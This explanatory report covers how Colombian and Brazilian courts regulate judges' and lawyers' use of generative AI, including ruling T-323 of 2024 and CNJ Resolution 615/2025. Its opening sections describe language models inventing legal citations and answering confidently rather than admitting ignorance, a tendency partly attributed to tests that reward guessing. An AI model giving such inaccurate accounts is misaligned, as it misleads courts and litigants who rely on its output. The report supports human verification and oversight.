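# How Latin American courts regulate generative AI use by judges and lawyers

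## The tools, the courts and the kinds of rules

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text from a written instruction. Since at least 2023, judges and lawyers in Latin America have used it to look up law, summarise case files and draft documents. The practice became widely known early that year, when a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT's answers in a judgment. Some users have since signed texts with invented citations, which refer to rulings, statutes or authors that do not exist, or attribute quotations to sources that do not contain them. Courts, legislatures and the bodies that run the courts have responded with rules of very different legal weight.

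Courts in the region also use an older kind of AI, which *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) calls predictive AI. It classifies cases and finds patterns in past data, but writes nothing new. One example is ATHOS, which Brazil's Superior Court of Justice created in 2019. According to *Brazil* (2026), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, ATHOS groups similar appeals so that the court can decide them together. Such a system may put an appeal in the wrong group, but it will not make up a precedent, as generative AI can.

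### How software comes to cite a ruling that does not exist

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. When a user types in a legal question, the model builds its answer one fragment at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. Unless it is connected to a search tool, it relies on statistical patterns from its training text and doesn't consult law reports or databases. It therefore tends to be accurate about rules that appear in thousands of documents and to make mistakes about details that appear in only a few.

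Citations are a particularly bad case because their form is so regular. Colombia's Constitutional Court, for instance, labels its rulings on tutelas (fast court actions to protect fundamental rights) with the letter T, a serial number and a year. A model can complete that pattern with a plausible number that belongs to no ruling, or to a ruling about something else, and the surrounding sentence will read as smoothly as if the citation were correct. Researchers call this kind of output hallucination.

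Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the false citations in United States court filings into five types:

- The cited case does not exist.
- The case name and the reference number belong to two different cases.
- The page reference is wrong.
- The quoted words do not appear in the case.
- The case is real but does not support the point.

Citing a real ruling for something it never decided can mislead a court as badly as citing an invented one, and the error is harder to catch because a search for the reference turns up a genuine document. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that such citations should also count as hallucinations. Under its standard, a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date.

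### How often current models guess

On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published new hallucination rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm defines this rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined or admitted that it did not know. The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, although Google had so far opened those two models only to selected users. On 17 November the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates for two newer OpenAI models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

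Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined to respond. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, or about five wrong answers per hundred questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 work out to roughly 17 per hundred.

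The test also does not measure legal citations. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original design as short questions with one exact answer, drawn from six fields, including law. The model has no search tools or documents and is instructed to answer only if confident. A lawyer who asks for a ten-page brief in Spanish, with precedents, is setting a quite different task. The figures do show that models tend to answer when they don't know, and how much this tendency varies between products. The paper cites earlier research that attributes the tendency partly to how developers test models. Most tests give credit for right answers and deduct nothing for wrong ones, so a guess always has a better expected score than a blank.

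In a study from the United States, Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations against legal databases. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. These figures are a lower bound on citation errors because they count only cases that did not exist or whose name and number did not match. The study does not cover the GPT-6 models.

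The closest evidence for Latin American law is from Colombia. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet access. On multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest got 57.7%. When the models had to write out an answer, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal norms they cited were correct; the rest were the wrong norm or did not exist. Models whose answers looked more responsive to the question tended to be less accurate, so readers who judge an answer by how well it reads may be misled. The exact scores deserve some caution because a single specialist reviewed the questions in most areas of law, and a chatbot with web search might do better.

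AI tools that search for documents before they write hallucinate less, but they still hallucinate. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools of this kind, including some that vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations, which found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Many of the AI rules for courts therefore impose a verification duty, which requires whoever signs or files a text to first check the AI output against original sources.

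Software can only partly take over that check. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system, built on GPT-5 with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors but only about half of the wrong page references. It also raised many false alarms.

### What the law already asks of a judgment

Latin American judges decide cases in written judgments that set out the facts, the evidence, the applicable law and the reasons for the outcome. The duty to give reasons is often in the constitution. Article 139 of Peru's constitution requires written reasons at every level of court, except for purely procedural orders. Article 93 of Brazil's constitution makes a decision without reasons void. Reasons let the losing party see why it lost and give a higher court something to review. If a judgment relies on a ruling that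 does not exist, that ruling cannot support the outcome, and an appeal court will not be able to find it.

Due process is the wider guarantee that parties get a fair hearing, including a chance to answer the evidence against them. Article 8 of the American Convention on Human Rights, the region's main human rights treaty, protects it. A chatbot can undermine this guarantee even when its answer is correct. *Response to call for inputs* (Camacho, 2025), a submission to the United Nations by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, describes an April 2024 ruling on a fatal traffic accident by the Superior Court of Pereira, in Colombia. The court had ChatGPT convert the victim's blood alcohol level into glasses of wine, beer or aguardiente, and used the result to explore whether the victim had caused the accident. It copied the answer into the ruling without consulting an expert.

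The court mentioned the tool in a footnote. Without that footnote, the parties could not have known where the estimate came from, let alone contested it. This is the main argument for a disclosure duty, which requires users to say that they used AI and, in some versions, which tool they used and how.

Article 8 also requires a "competent, independent, and impartial tribunal, previously established by law." Lawyers in the region call this the right to the *juez natural*, the lawfully appointed judge. Before a dispute arises, the law must settle which court hears that kind of case. Article 18 of Argentina's constitution, for example, forbids trial by special commissions. The original worry was that a government would pick its own judges. The argument about AI is that if software in effect decides a case, the litigant has not had the judge the law provides. This argument leads to the non-delegation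 rule, under which a human judge must assess the evidence, reason and decide.

It is hard to say exactly where delegation begins. Camacho separates auxiliary uses of AI, such as summarising a file or doing arithmetic, from substitutive uses, such as writing the reasoning of a decision, and warns that the line between them can be thin. She classes a Peruvian judge's use of ChatGPT in a March 2023 ruling as auxiliary. The judge used it to work out how much each parent should pay towards a child's maintenance, in proportion to income. But one could reasonably call this use substitutive, because the parents' shares were a large part of what the court had to decide and the judge did not explain why a chatbot was suitable for the calculation.

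The duty to give reasons, due process and the right to a lawfully appointed judge all predate generative AI, and they apply even in courts that have issued no rules or guidance on it.

### Who makes the rules, and with what force

Legislatures pass statutes, including the procedural codes that govern how cases proceed. Constitutional and supreme courts interpret the constitution and can extend existing guarantees to new technology. Judicial councils administer a country's courts, and some, such as Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), also discipline judges. Argentina's provincial high courts also issue administrative rules for their provinces' judiciaries. Bar associations advise lawyers and in many places discipline them.

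The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest. Within one country, a weaker instrument cannot validly contradict a stronger one. Regulations of judicial councils and provincial high courts have comparable force, each within its own court system.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Everyone, including the legislature | Article 93 of Brazil's constitution: a decision without reasons is void |
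| Constitutional court ruling | The parties; other courts to a degree that varies by country | Colombia's ruling T-323 of 2024, on a judge's use of ChatGPT |
| Statute or procedural code | Judges, lawyers and parties | Argentina's Law 27,063, on federal criminal procedure: evidence must be lawful |
| Judicial council regulation | Judges and court staff | Brazil's CNJ Resolution 615/2025, on AI in the judiciary |
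| Provincial high court regulation | Judges and court staff of that province | San Juan's General Agreement 102/2024, on generative AI |
| Guidance | Nobody directly | The Buenos Aires city bar's July 2025 guide on AI for lawyers |

A document's title doesn't reliably show its place in this order. San Juan's protocol requires staff to obtain authorisation and complete training before they use an AI tool, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Argentina*, even though "protocol" sounds like advice. The table also shows why rules for judges and lawyers often come from different sources. A council or high court can give orders to its own staff, but duties for lawyers usually have to come from a procedural code or the profession's own rules of ethics.

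Argentina is a federation, so its court rules come from many sources. Its constitution gives the national Congress the power to write the main codes of substantive law, such as the civil and criminal codes, for the whole country. The provinces keep every power they have not handed over, and they must organise their own courts. Each of the 23 provinces therefore writes its own procedural codes, and the federal courts and the City of Buenos Aires have theirs. Two provinces may apply the same civil code to a contract while only one requires lawyers to disclose AI use. As of August 2025, the Blavatnik School of Government found no nationwide statute on AI in Argentine court proceedings, but it found protocols in several provinces, including Jujuy, Río Negro and Santa Fe.

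Brazil is a federation too, but its procedural law is national and a single council, the CNJ, oversees nearly all its courts. One resolution can therefore reach judges across the country. Ferrari and colleagues attribute much of Brazil's lead in judicial AI to this centralised structure. Ferrari is a federal judge and sat on the CNJ's working group on generative AI.

### Mandatory, penalised, enforced

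Three properties of a rule are easy to confuse: whether it is binding, whether it specifies a penalty, and whether anyone imposes that penalty.

A binding rule is one that judges or lawyers must obey and whose breach can have a legal consequence, whether that consequence appears in the rule itself or in another law. A text is mandatory if its issuer has the power to command the people it addresses and uses that power. It need not name a penalty. San Juan's protocol binds court staff and says that those who break it may face disciplinary measures. When a mandatory text has no penalty clause, general law may supply the consequence. Disciplinary statutes cover judges who neglect their duties, and procedural codes let judges impose fines for bad-faith litigation, meaning dishonest or reckless conduct in a case. A higher court can also annul a judgment, declaring it void because of a serious defect.

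Guidance, or soft law, recommends conduct or states principles and has no penalty of its own, but ignoring it can still lead to a penalty if the same conduct breaks another rule. In August 2025 a court of appeals in the Argentine province of Santa Fe formally admonished a lawyer for citing non-existent case law that AI had generated, and reported him to the Rosario bar association. The court did so even though the province's AI protocol, adopted that April, covered judges, officials and court employees but not lawyers.

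Enforcement is the hardest of the three to establish from outside, because someone has to notice the breach and complain, and the resulting decision has to be public. The Blavatnik School of Government recounts the case of a Brazilian judge who signed a draft in which a clerk had included case law fabricated by ChatGPT. A regional inspectorate shelved the case because it saw no disciplinary offence, but the CNJ then decided that it needed investigation. The outcome is confidential, so the public knows that the CNJ used a disciplinary route but not whether the judge received any penalty.

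## How a constitutional ruling became rules for judges in Colombia

Colombia's rules on AI in court began with a dispute over a child's therapy fees. In August 2022 a single mother in Cartagena, living in extreme poverty, asked her son's health insurer to waive the charges for his autism treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. The insurer did not grant the waiver, and she brought a tutela. A municipal judge ruled for her in December 2022. The insurer appealed, and the appeal judge used ChatGPT in writing his judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) reviewed that judgment in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), from which these details come. The ruling, issued on 2 August 2024, set conditions for judges who use such tools.

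### Four questions at the end of a judgment

The circuit labour court judge who heard the appeal confirmed the first ruling on 30 January 2023. His reasons had eleven numbered parts. The ninth listed the applicable constitutional provisions, and the tenth set out a precedent, Judgment T-674 of 2016, in which the Constitutional Court had ordered an insurer to waive the same charges and provide transport for another boy with autism. In the eleventh, he found that the insurer had not disproved the mother's statement that she could not pay, so the charges were a barrier to the boy's treatment.

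He announced only then that he would use generative AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted". He copied in four questions and the answers he had received from the free version of ChatGPT 3.5. He first asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the charges for therapy, and the answer was yes, under Law 1753 of 2015. He then asked whether courts should grant tutelas in such cases. The answer was that a tutela was likely to succeed if the charges were harming the child's right to health, but that every case depends on its facts. His third question was whether the charges were a barrier to health care, and the answer was yes in some cases, especially for poor families. Finally, he asked whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The answer was yes, with no ruling cited.

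The judge added that he wanted to save drafting time, not to replace his own decision, and that he had checked the information. If he did, he missed an error. Law 1753 is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018, and the exemption comes from other rules.

### How the Court examined the tool

Lower courts send their tutela judgments to the Constitutional Court, which chooses a small share of them for review. In April 2023, a selection panel did not choose this case. Two justices and the national ombudsman's office asked the Court to reconsider, partly because no Colombian statute or constitutional ruling covered AI in judicial reasoning, and another panel then selected it. The reporting justice, Juan Carlos Cortés González, ordered the appeal judge to give a sworn statement. He also sought evidence from universities, digital rights groups, associations of judges, government bodies and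 OpenAI.

In March 2024 three members of his staff repeated the consultation with ChatGPT 3.5, each using a separate device and account. One typed the judge's questions unchanged. Another began each question by identifying as a Colombian labour judge, and the third as a law student at a Colombian university. The unchanged first question now produced a generic answer that exemptions vary by country and that the user should ask the local health system. The staff member posing as a labour judge received an answer about Colombian law that cited Law 100 of 1993 and made the exemption depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The one posing as a student received a list of things to look up, including Law 1751 of 2015. None of the three answers repeated the claim about Law 1753.

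The experiment was rough, since the staff ran each version once and accidentally left the third question out of the unchanged set. It does support the Corte Constitucional's modest conclusion that the answers change over time and with the context the user supplies. The Court also inferred that ChatGPT knows its own limits, because when the staff asked whether it could issue a judicial decision, it answered that it could not. This inference is weaker, because ChatGPT produces answers about its own abilities by the same process as its answers about Colombian health law, which the Court had good reason to distrust.

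### Had the machine replaced the judge?

The legal question was whether the appeal judgment violated due process, either because ChatGPT had taken the place of the lawfully appointed judge or because its text had left the decision without proper reasons.

On the first point, the Corte Constitucional held that Colombian law requires the lawfully appointed judge to be a human being. If an AI system makes the decision and no judge assesses and determines the matter, the decision is invalid, regardless of the case's complexity. A judge can also violate the guarantee without handing over the whole decision, by using AI in place of the human reasoning needed to interpret the facts and the evidence, give reasons, or reach the outcome.

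On the second point, the Court applied its existing case law on defective reasons to hallucinations. Under that case law, a judgment's reasons can be defective because they are absent, contradictory, incomplete or false. The Court wrote that reasons may be false when a judge fails to notice a hallucination and bases the decision on it.

The Court concluded that the Cartagena judge had done the reasoning himself and that his decision was completely valid. The deciding factor was the order of the judgment, in which he stated his thesis, found the rules, identified a matching precedent and resolved the dispute before he introduced ChatGPT. He gave the same account in his statement. He said he had found his case law through ordinary database searches and that the AI text was only "doctrine without scholars", meaning legal commentary with no author. ChatGPT had not assessed any evidence either.

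The order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge reasoned. He could have consulted ChatGPT first and written about it last, and his testimony served his own interest. A stronger reason for the result is that the judgment stands without the ChatGPT passage. If the four questions and answers were removed, the constitutional provisions, the precedent and the finding about the family's means would all remain. The mistake about Law 1753 did not void the judgment because the outcome did not depend on it, even though the Court wrote elsewhere that false AI output can make a judgment's reasons false and so invalid. The case would be different if a judgment's only authority were a hallucination, and Colombian courts have since set aside decisions over invented citations.

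### The faults the Court still found

The Corte Constitucional let the judgment stand but called the judge's use of the tool improper. He had respected privacy by entering no personal data about the boy or details of the case, but he fell short on transparency and responsibility.

Transparency might seem an odd complaint, because he had announced the tool and printed every question and answer. The Court considered this only a partial account. Its own exercise had shown that answers depend on context, and he had not explained how he approached the tool. The Court then listed what a judge must do to satisfy the disclosure duty:

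- tell the parties that the judge used AI;
- explain why the judge is competent to use it, for example by pointing to training;
- describe how the system works, including its capabilities and limits;
- give an account of its use that is understandable and complete;
- disclose the data used and the place of the output in the decision;
- justify why the tool was necessary and suitable.

The main fault the Court found on responsibility was the wrong statute. It also objected to the judge's questions, which in effect asked a general-purpose tool how to resolve the case and gave it no context about Colombian law. The Court distinguished descriptive questions from normative ones. A judge may ask what autism spectrum disorder is, or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, but must treat the answers as risky. A judge may not ask an unspecialised and unauthorised tool how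 to decide a case. The judge's second question, whether courts should grant such tutelas, was plainly normative and therefore not allowed.

The Court's last complaint was that the AI passage made the judgment less clear by adding arguments the decision did not need. Judges have a duty to write judgments that people can understand.

### What binds and what only exhorts

The ruling contains seven orders. The seventh is a routine instruction to the Court's registry to send the official notice. The other six differ in whom they address and how firmly.

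| Order | Addressee | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third | The parties, chiefly the insurer | Partly confirm the appeal judgment; extend transport from therapy to all the boy's care; make sure clinics apply the fee waiver | Binding |
| Fourth, opening part | All judges | Assess the proper use of ChatGPT and similar tools, consider best practice and protect due process | Exhortation |
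| Fourth, second part | All judicial officials and employees | Apply twelve principles | Mandatory wording |
| Fifth | The judicial council | Publish a guide, manual or guideline on generative AI within four months of notification | Binding |
| Sixth | The judicial council | Circulate the ruling to every court and continue training | Binding |

The fourth order is unclear about whether the twelve principles are binding. It opens with *exhortar*, a verb Colombian courts use to urge rather than command, but under its second paragraph officials and employees "shall apply" the principles. In its reasons, the Corte Constitucional called them "guiding criteria", which sounds less binding than "shall apply".

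The most coherent reading of the ruling is that judges may choose whether to use AI but must follow the principles if they do. The Court's reasons support this reading because they are worded as binding. The Court wrote that staff who used AI had to apply its parameters, especially when writing decisions, until the judicial council issued its guidelines. It also held that a judge breaches legal duties by delegating reasoning to AI, hiding its use from the parties, failing to check the output rigorously, or neglecting to protect personal data.

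Five of the twelve principles restate duties already described: transparency, responsibility, privacy, the non-delegation rule (which the Court called "non-substitution of human rationality"), and serious verification of sources. Others are risk prevention, equality, and suitability, which requires that the technology make access to justice easier or faster. "Human control" means that people affected by an AI-assisted decision must be able to get the relevant information and challenge the decision before a human authority. The remaining three are ethical standards of conduct, conformity with the judiciary's collective good practice, and continuous monitoring as law and technology change.

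The ruling's scope is not fully settled. A tutela judgment normally binds only the parties. The Court can extend it to others in the same situation, an effect called *inter comunis*, and did so here in its reasons because neither the judicial council nor Congress had yet regulated the matter. However, none of the seven orders repeats the extension. For proceedings other than tutelas, the Court wrote only that its reasoning could serve as a point of reference, although the fourth order is addressed to all judicial staff without distinction. This uncertainty may matter little in practice, because due process applies in every kind of case and the Court noted that a party could challenge improper AI use by requesting annulment, appealing, or filing a new tutela against the decision.

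### The brief for the guidelines

The ruling's fifth order directed the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, Colombia's judicial council, to issue a regulation. The Corte Constitucional listed ten points that the regulation had to include at least, several of which refer to rules earlier in the ruling, and required the regulation to be consistent with the ruling as a whole.

Courts may use AI for administration and paperwork, such as assigning cases, scheduling hearings and classifying files. They may use it to support judicial work, such as finding case law, following a line of precedent or spotting recurring issues. The Court gave the example of Pretoria, a tool it uses to follow tutela proceedings. Courts may also use AI to correct and summarise texts, provided that a person checks the result for accuracy and coherence.

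The Court required that support tasks not involve creating content, interpreting facts or solving cases. This condition is hard to apply because generative AI creates content by definition, and even summarizing a witness statement involves some interpretation. Read literally, it would rule out most of what a judge might want from a chatbot. But elsewhere in the ruling, the Court accepted that AI could help with a first round of research and later with wording, so a looser reading seems closer to what it meant.

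**Excluded uses.** Judges must themselves decide which evidence to admit, interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give reasons and reach the decision. To decide whether to admit evidence, a judge must assess whether it is lawful, relevant and useful, and often balance competing rights. If an AI tool invents a formal requirement, a court could exclude evidence it should have heard.

The guidelines had to guarantee transparency, responsibility and privacy as the ruling defines them, so the ruling's six-part disclosure list still applies. Judges must also check sources and look for supporting case law and commentary to confirm that information is real, appropriate to the case and faithful to the facts and the law. A heavy caseload does not excuse them from this duty, and the Court considered it inadmissible, even for the sake of efficiency, to put AI text into judgments without any checks.

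The ruling is strictest on personal data. Colombian case law sorts information into four classes: public, such as final judgments; semi-private, such as a person's dealings with social security bodies; private, such as medical records; and reserved, such as genetic data or a person's ideology. The Court held that judges may not enter case data from the last three classes into a privately owned AI system. So a judge could paste a published final ruling into ChatGPT for a summary, but not a claimant's medical history. The Court pointed out that ChatGPT's terms of use let OpenAI use what people type in to develop its products. It also warned that a judge who hands over evidence this way could face disciplinary or criminal liability.

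The Court told judges to avoid "black box" AI tools, whose internal processing outsiders cannot follow, and to make sure that a tool had been trained on recent, sufficient and relevant data for Colombia. ChatGPT 3.5 did not meet that standard. The Court did not list approved products, but it encouraged the judiciary to build its own specialised platform, which would let it control the data and security.

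The guidelines had to identify a person responsible for each use of AI, and AI output had to be in language people can understand. The Council had to monitor AI use across the courts and publish the results. The Court urged the Council to find cases in which staff had used AI in decisions, so that it could take judicial or administrative measures. The course for people entering the judiciary had to include a module on AI.

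The Council also had to coordinate with Congress, the government, judicial staff, other public authorities and international agencies on what the courts need from AI. The Court acknowledged that the judiciary was already holding training sessions, academic events and working groups on the ethical use of AI.

### The circular and the Agreement

The Council first dealt with its duty to circulate the ruling. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024), dated 23 September, went to court staff throughout the country. The one-page letter created no duties of its own. It contained a link to the ruling, a plain-language explainer, and an announcement of further training through the judicial school.

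The explainer probably matters more than the letter, because few busy judges will read a ruling of well over a hundred pages. In the explainer, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura retold the Cartagena case, reproduced the six-part disclosure list, and told staff that they had to apply the Court's parameters until guidelines appeared. It also described AI as possible support for writing and making judicial decisions. Its list of permitted uses omits the condition that support tasks must not create content or interpret facts. Under the ruling's fourth order, staff "shall apply" the principles, but the Consejo introduces them by calling their adoption and application "necessary". The explainer doesn't contradict the ruling, but someone who read only the explainer would think the rules were slightly more permissive than they are.

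Members of the Council approved the guidelines on 11 December 2024, and the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) is dated 16 December. According to its title, it adopts guidelines for the "respectful, responsible, safe and ethical" use of AI in the judiciary. This is broader than the Court's order, which concerned generative AI and ChatGPT in particular. The opening recital, in the English version of the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024), links new technology in the courts to better access to justice, which is also the test of suitability in the Court's last principle.

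The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Technical Document* (2024) is a longer text that underlies the Agreement. The Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, which keeps a register of public-sector AI instruments, describes the document as the basis for the guidelines that the Court had ordered. It applies to all judicial staff and sets out how courts should choose, adopt, use and supervise AI systems, and how they should train people. It covers the stages from planning and data collection to evaluation, but not retiring a system.

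It is unclear whether the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's Agreement is mandatory. Its name suggests guidance, and the university's register files it under "Guidelines and Guides". But the register puts the technical document in the same category and marks that document as mandatory. The Council issued the Agreement under article 257(3) of the constitution, which empowers it to make the regulations that the justice system needs to function. The fifth order asked for a "guide, manual or guideline" but called the result a regulation in the same sentence.

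On balance, the Agreement is binding on judges and court staff because the body that issued it has authority over them, used its regulatory power, and acted under an order from the Constitutional Court. Not every line is mandatory, however, since the technical document mixes principles with recommendations. The twelve principles also remain relevant. Although the Court's interim parameters were to apply only until the guidelines appeared, the second part of the fourth order has no end date.

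Colombia's disciplinary code punishes only conduct that a statute describes as an offence, and an agreement of the Council is not a statute. A judge who ignores the guidelines therefore risks punishment only if the same conduct also breaches a statutory duty, such as the duty to give reasons or to keep case information confidential. The National Commission of Judicial Discipline, not the Council, decides such cases. Litigants may benefit more from having the judgment annulled, which depends on due process and not on the Agreement.

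### Objections and replies

The Constitutional Court heard many of the objections to its approach before it ruled. Two civil society organisations, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, argued in a joint intervention, among other things, that a chatbot might favour North American or European case law because far more of its training data comes from the global North than from the South. The user could not detect this, because nobody can trace which sources lie behind a given answer.

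The Corte Constitucional largely accepted the point. It reasoned that if judges must be impartial, their tools should be too, and it required judges to make sure that a tool had been trained on relevant Colombian data. This requirement is unsatisfying because an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot check the training data. The Court itself observed that OpenAI's training methods were unclear. The duty to verify output against Colombian sources is a better response because judges can carry it out. It catches foreign doctrine presented as Colombian law but does less about subtler bias in how an answer frames the issue.

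Karisma and El Veinte also argued that machine learning, even in a system that updates itself constantly, relies on historical data and so leaves no room for innovation. The Court agreed in part, saying that ChatGPT could respond to new situations, but did so by generalising from what it had already processed. That claim about the technology was made in 2023 and is a poor basis for a lasting rule, but the non-delegation rule does not depend on it. The Court adopted that rule because the law gives the power to judge to a human being, which would remain true even if the software reasoned better than the judge.

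Academic interveners focused on reliability and data. The engineering faculty of the Universidad de la Sabana warned that a judge might receive obsolete law, invented sources or a mixture of different countries' legislation, and noted that the model's information stopped in September 2021. It wanted a human expert to check the output, and the Court made this a duty. The School of Government at the Universidad de los Andes recommended a privacy risk assessment, encryption, restricted access and staff training. It also said the judiciary should remain chiefly responsible for the data even if it delegated the work. The Court went further by barring all non-public case data from privately owned systems.

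A citizen, Daniel Cortés, intervened on the mother's side and asked the Court to uphold the outcome but strike the ChatGPT passages from the appeal judgment. He argued that the passages violated both parties' due process rights because they contained legal errors and judges had no training in the tool. The Court answered that the decision rested on the judge's own reasoning, so there was no violation to remedy. It also thought a ban on AI in the courts would be naive. But Cortés had not asked the Court to undo the result, and his request had practical merit, because the Court left a passage it had found inaccurate in a judgment it partly confirmed.

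The evidence behind the ruling is also uneven. To show the danger of relying on internet text, the Court claimed that about 62% of online information is unreliable, unverified or possibly false. The figure appears in a submission from the organisation Mujeres TIC. The Court attributed it to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, but its footnote links only to that office's home page. The case for verification does not depend on this figure, because the error about Law 1753 is better evidence for it.

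The more serious difficulty is that judges have an incentive not to disclose their AI use. The Corte Constitucional recognised that AI use in judgments had come to light only when judges declared it, and that there might be other, unknown cases. It then imposed a disclosure duty that the Cartagena judge failed to meet, even though he had printed his questions and the answers in full. A judge who discloses a little therefore invites criticism for not disclosing enough, while one who says nothing will probably go unnoticed. The strongest counterargument is that the Court praised the judge's conduct as innovative and loyal and upheld his decision, so he suffered little for his candour. The Court also urged the Council to look for undeclared use, but unless that monitoring happens, the incentive to stay silent remains.

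The Court raised an objection to its own position, that a tool may add work if a judge must research with it and then verify everything it produces. The only solution it offered was a specialised platform for the judiciary. The problem is small for tasks that are quick to check, such as summarising a document the judge has already read. It is largest for legal research, where the judge has to look up every source and also search for authorities that the tool left out.

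### Where the rules stood in 2026

In July 2026, practitioners still used the ruling and the Agreement as reference points. *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Ceballos, 2026) reports on a radio panel where Mauricio Rodríguez, a magistrate of the National Commission of Judicial Discipline, credited T-323 with establishing a guarantee of a "human judge". He said AI may not supply the reasons for a decision, evaluate evidence or assess how a person behaved, but it may handle administrative tasks, write summaries and locate material that helps with drafting. The lawyer Daniel Largacha similarly said that AI can help consolidate and summarise the evidence in a large case, but that weighing it is the judge's job.

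Rodríguez also said that the commission had issued a decision on 13 May 2026 defining the operational and support tasks for which the judiciary may use AI. Unlike the Council, the commission can punish judges, and a judge who goes beyond the uses it has defined has a harder time claiming that the limits were unclear.

Undisclosed AI use remains hard to detect. Another panellist, the lawyer Jennifer Olivero, described a ruling in which a civil cassation chamber had allegedly left a chatbot's closing offer of further help in the final text. If her account is right, the AI use came to light through careless editing rather than the duty to disclose it.

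Neither the ruling nor the Agreement covers lawyers who file invented citations, the subject of the Supreme Court's order AC739-2026.

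## How Brazil's judicial council regulates AI in the courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued its first AI rules in 2020 on its own authority, whereas Colombia's judicial council wrote its guidelines because a court ordered it to. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced the 2020 rules with a binding text of 47 articles, which covers both the systems that courts build and the chatbots that judges subscribe to on their own. It regulates software in more detail than Colombia's ruling T-323, but its disclosure duty is weaker because judges who draft rulings with generative AI do not have to tell the parties.

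### Which courts the council can bind

A constitutional amendment created the CNJ in 2004. Under article 103-B of the constitution, the council supervises the courts' administration and finances, checks that judges perform their duties, and may issue regulations on these matters. Ramos (2026) points out in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* that under the council's internal rules, its resolutions are binding from publication, and a judge who ignores one risks administrative proceedings. He adds that judges and court staff tend to comply at once, without much thought about the limits of the council's power.

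The CNJ cannot regulate the Supreme Federal Court, which upheld the council's creation in 2005 and classed it as an administrative body ranking below the court. Resolution 615 therefore binds the state, federal, labour, electoral and military courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, while the Supreme Federal Court sets its own rules. The CNJ also cannot regulate the audit courts (*tribunais de contas*) because, despite their name, they are not part of the judiciary.

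The resolution imposes duties on courts, judges, court staff and the companies that supply them. The CNJ classifies lawyers, prosecutors and litigants as "external users", who have a right to certain information but no obligations. Penalties for lawyers who file invented citations come from other rules.

### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The CNJ adopted Resolution 332 in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It covered the ethics, transparency and governance of the AI tools courts used at the time, mostly to manage cases. In November 2023 the council set up a working group on generative AI. From 25 to 27 September 2024 it held a public hearing, where judges, civil society, experts and public and private institutions suggested changes.

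In September 2024, the CNJ (2024) presented its draft as an amendment to Resolution 332. On 18 February 2025, the CNJ (2025) approved a separate resolution with its own chapter of definitions, and the final version repealed Resolution 332. As a result, the same rules now apply to an older system that groups similar appeals and to a chatbot that drafts rulings.

The CNJ published the resolution in its official gazette on 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days later, in mid-July. Courts had twelve months from publication, until mid-March 2026, to make existing systems comply.

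### Banned, high-risk and low-risk uses

Article 10 bans four kinds of system outright. Courts may not develop or use systems that:

- give results no human can review, or leave the user wholly dependent on them;
- assess people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasons for a decision, or profile people to support decisions in labour cases;
- rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are;
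- use biometric patterns to recognise emotions.

A criminal court therefore could not use software to score a defendant's risk of reoffending and then cite the score as a reason for refusing release. It also could not use a camera system to detect fear or anger in a witness's face. If a system already in use turns out to be banned, the court must shut it down and record the reason in Sinapses, the CNJ's national platform for AI models.

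Everything else is either high-risk or low-risk. An annex to the resolution lists five high-risk and eight low-risk purposes. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcribing a hearing; summarising documents | Judging whether evidence is suitable and how much weight it deserves |
| Facts | Sorting and grouping case files | Deciding whether facts amount to a crime |
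| Law | Finding relevant precedents; detecting patterns in past decisions | Concluding how a rule or precedent applies to specific facts, including the amount of damages |
| People | Anonymising documents | Profiling behaviour; monitoring people with facial recognition |

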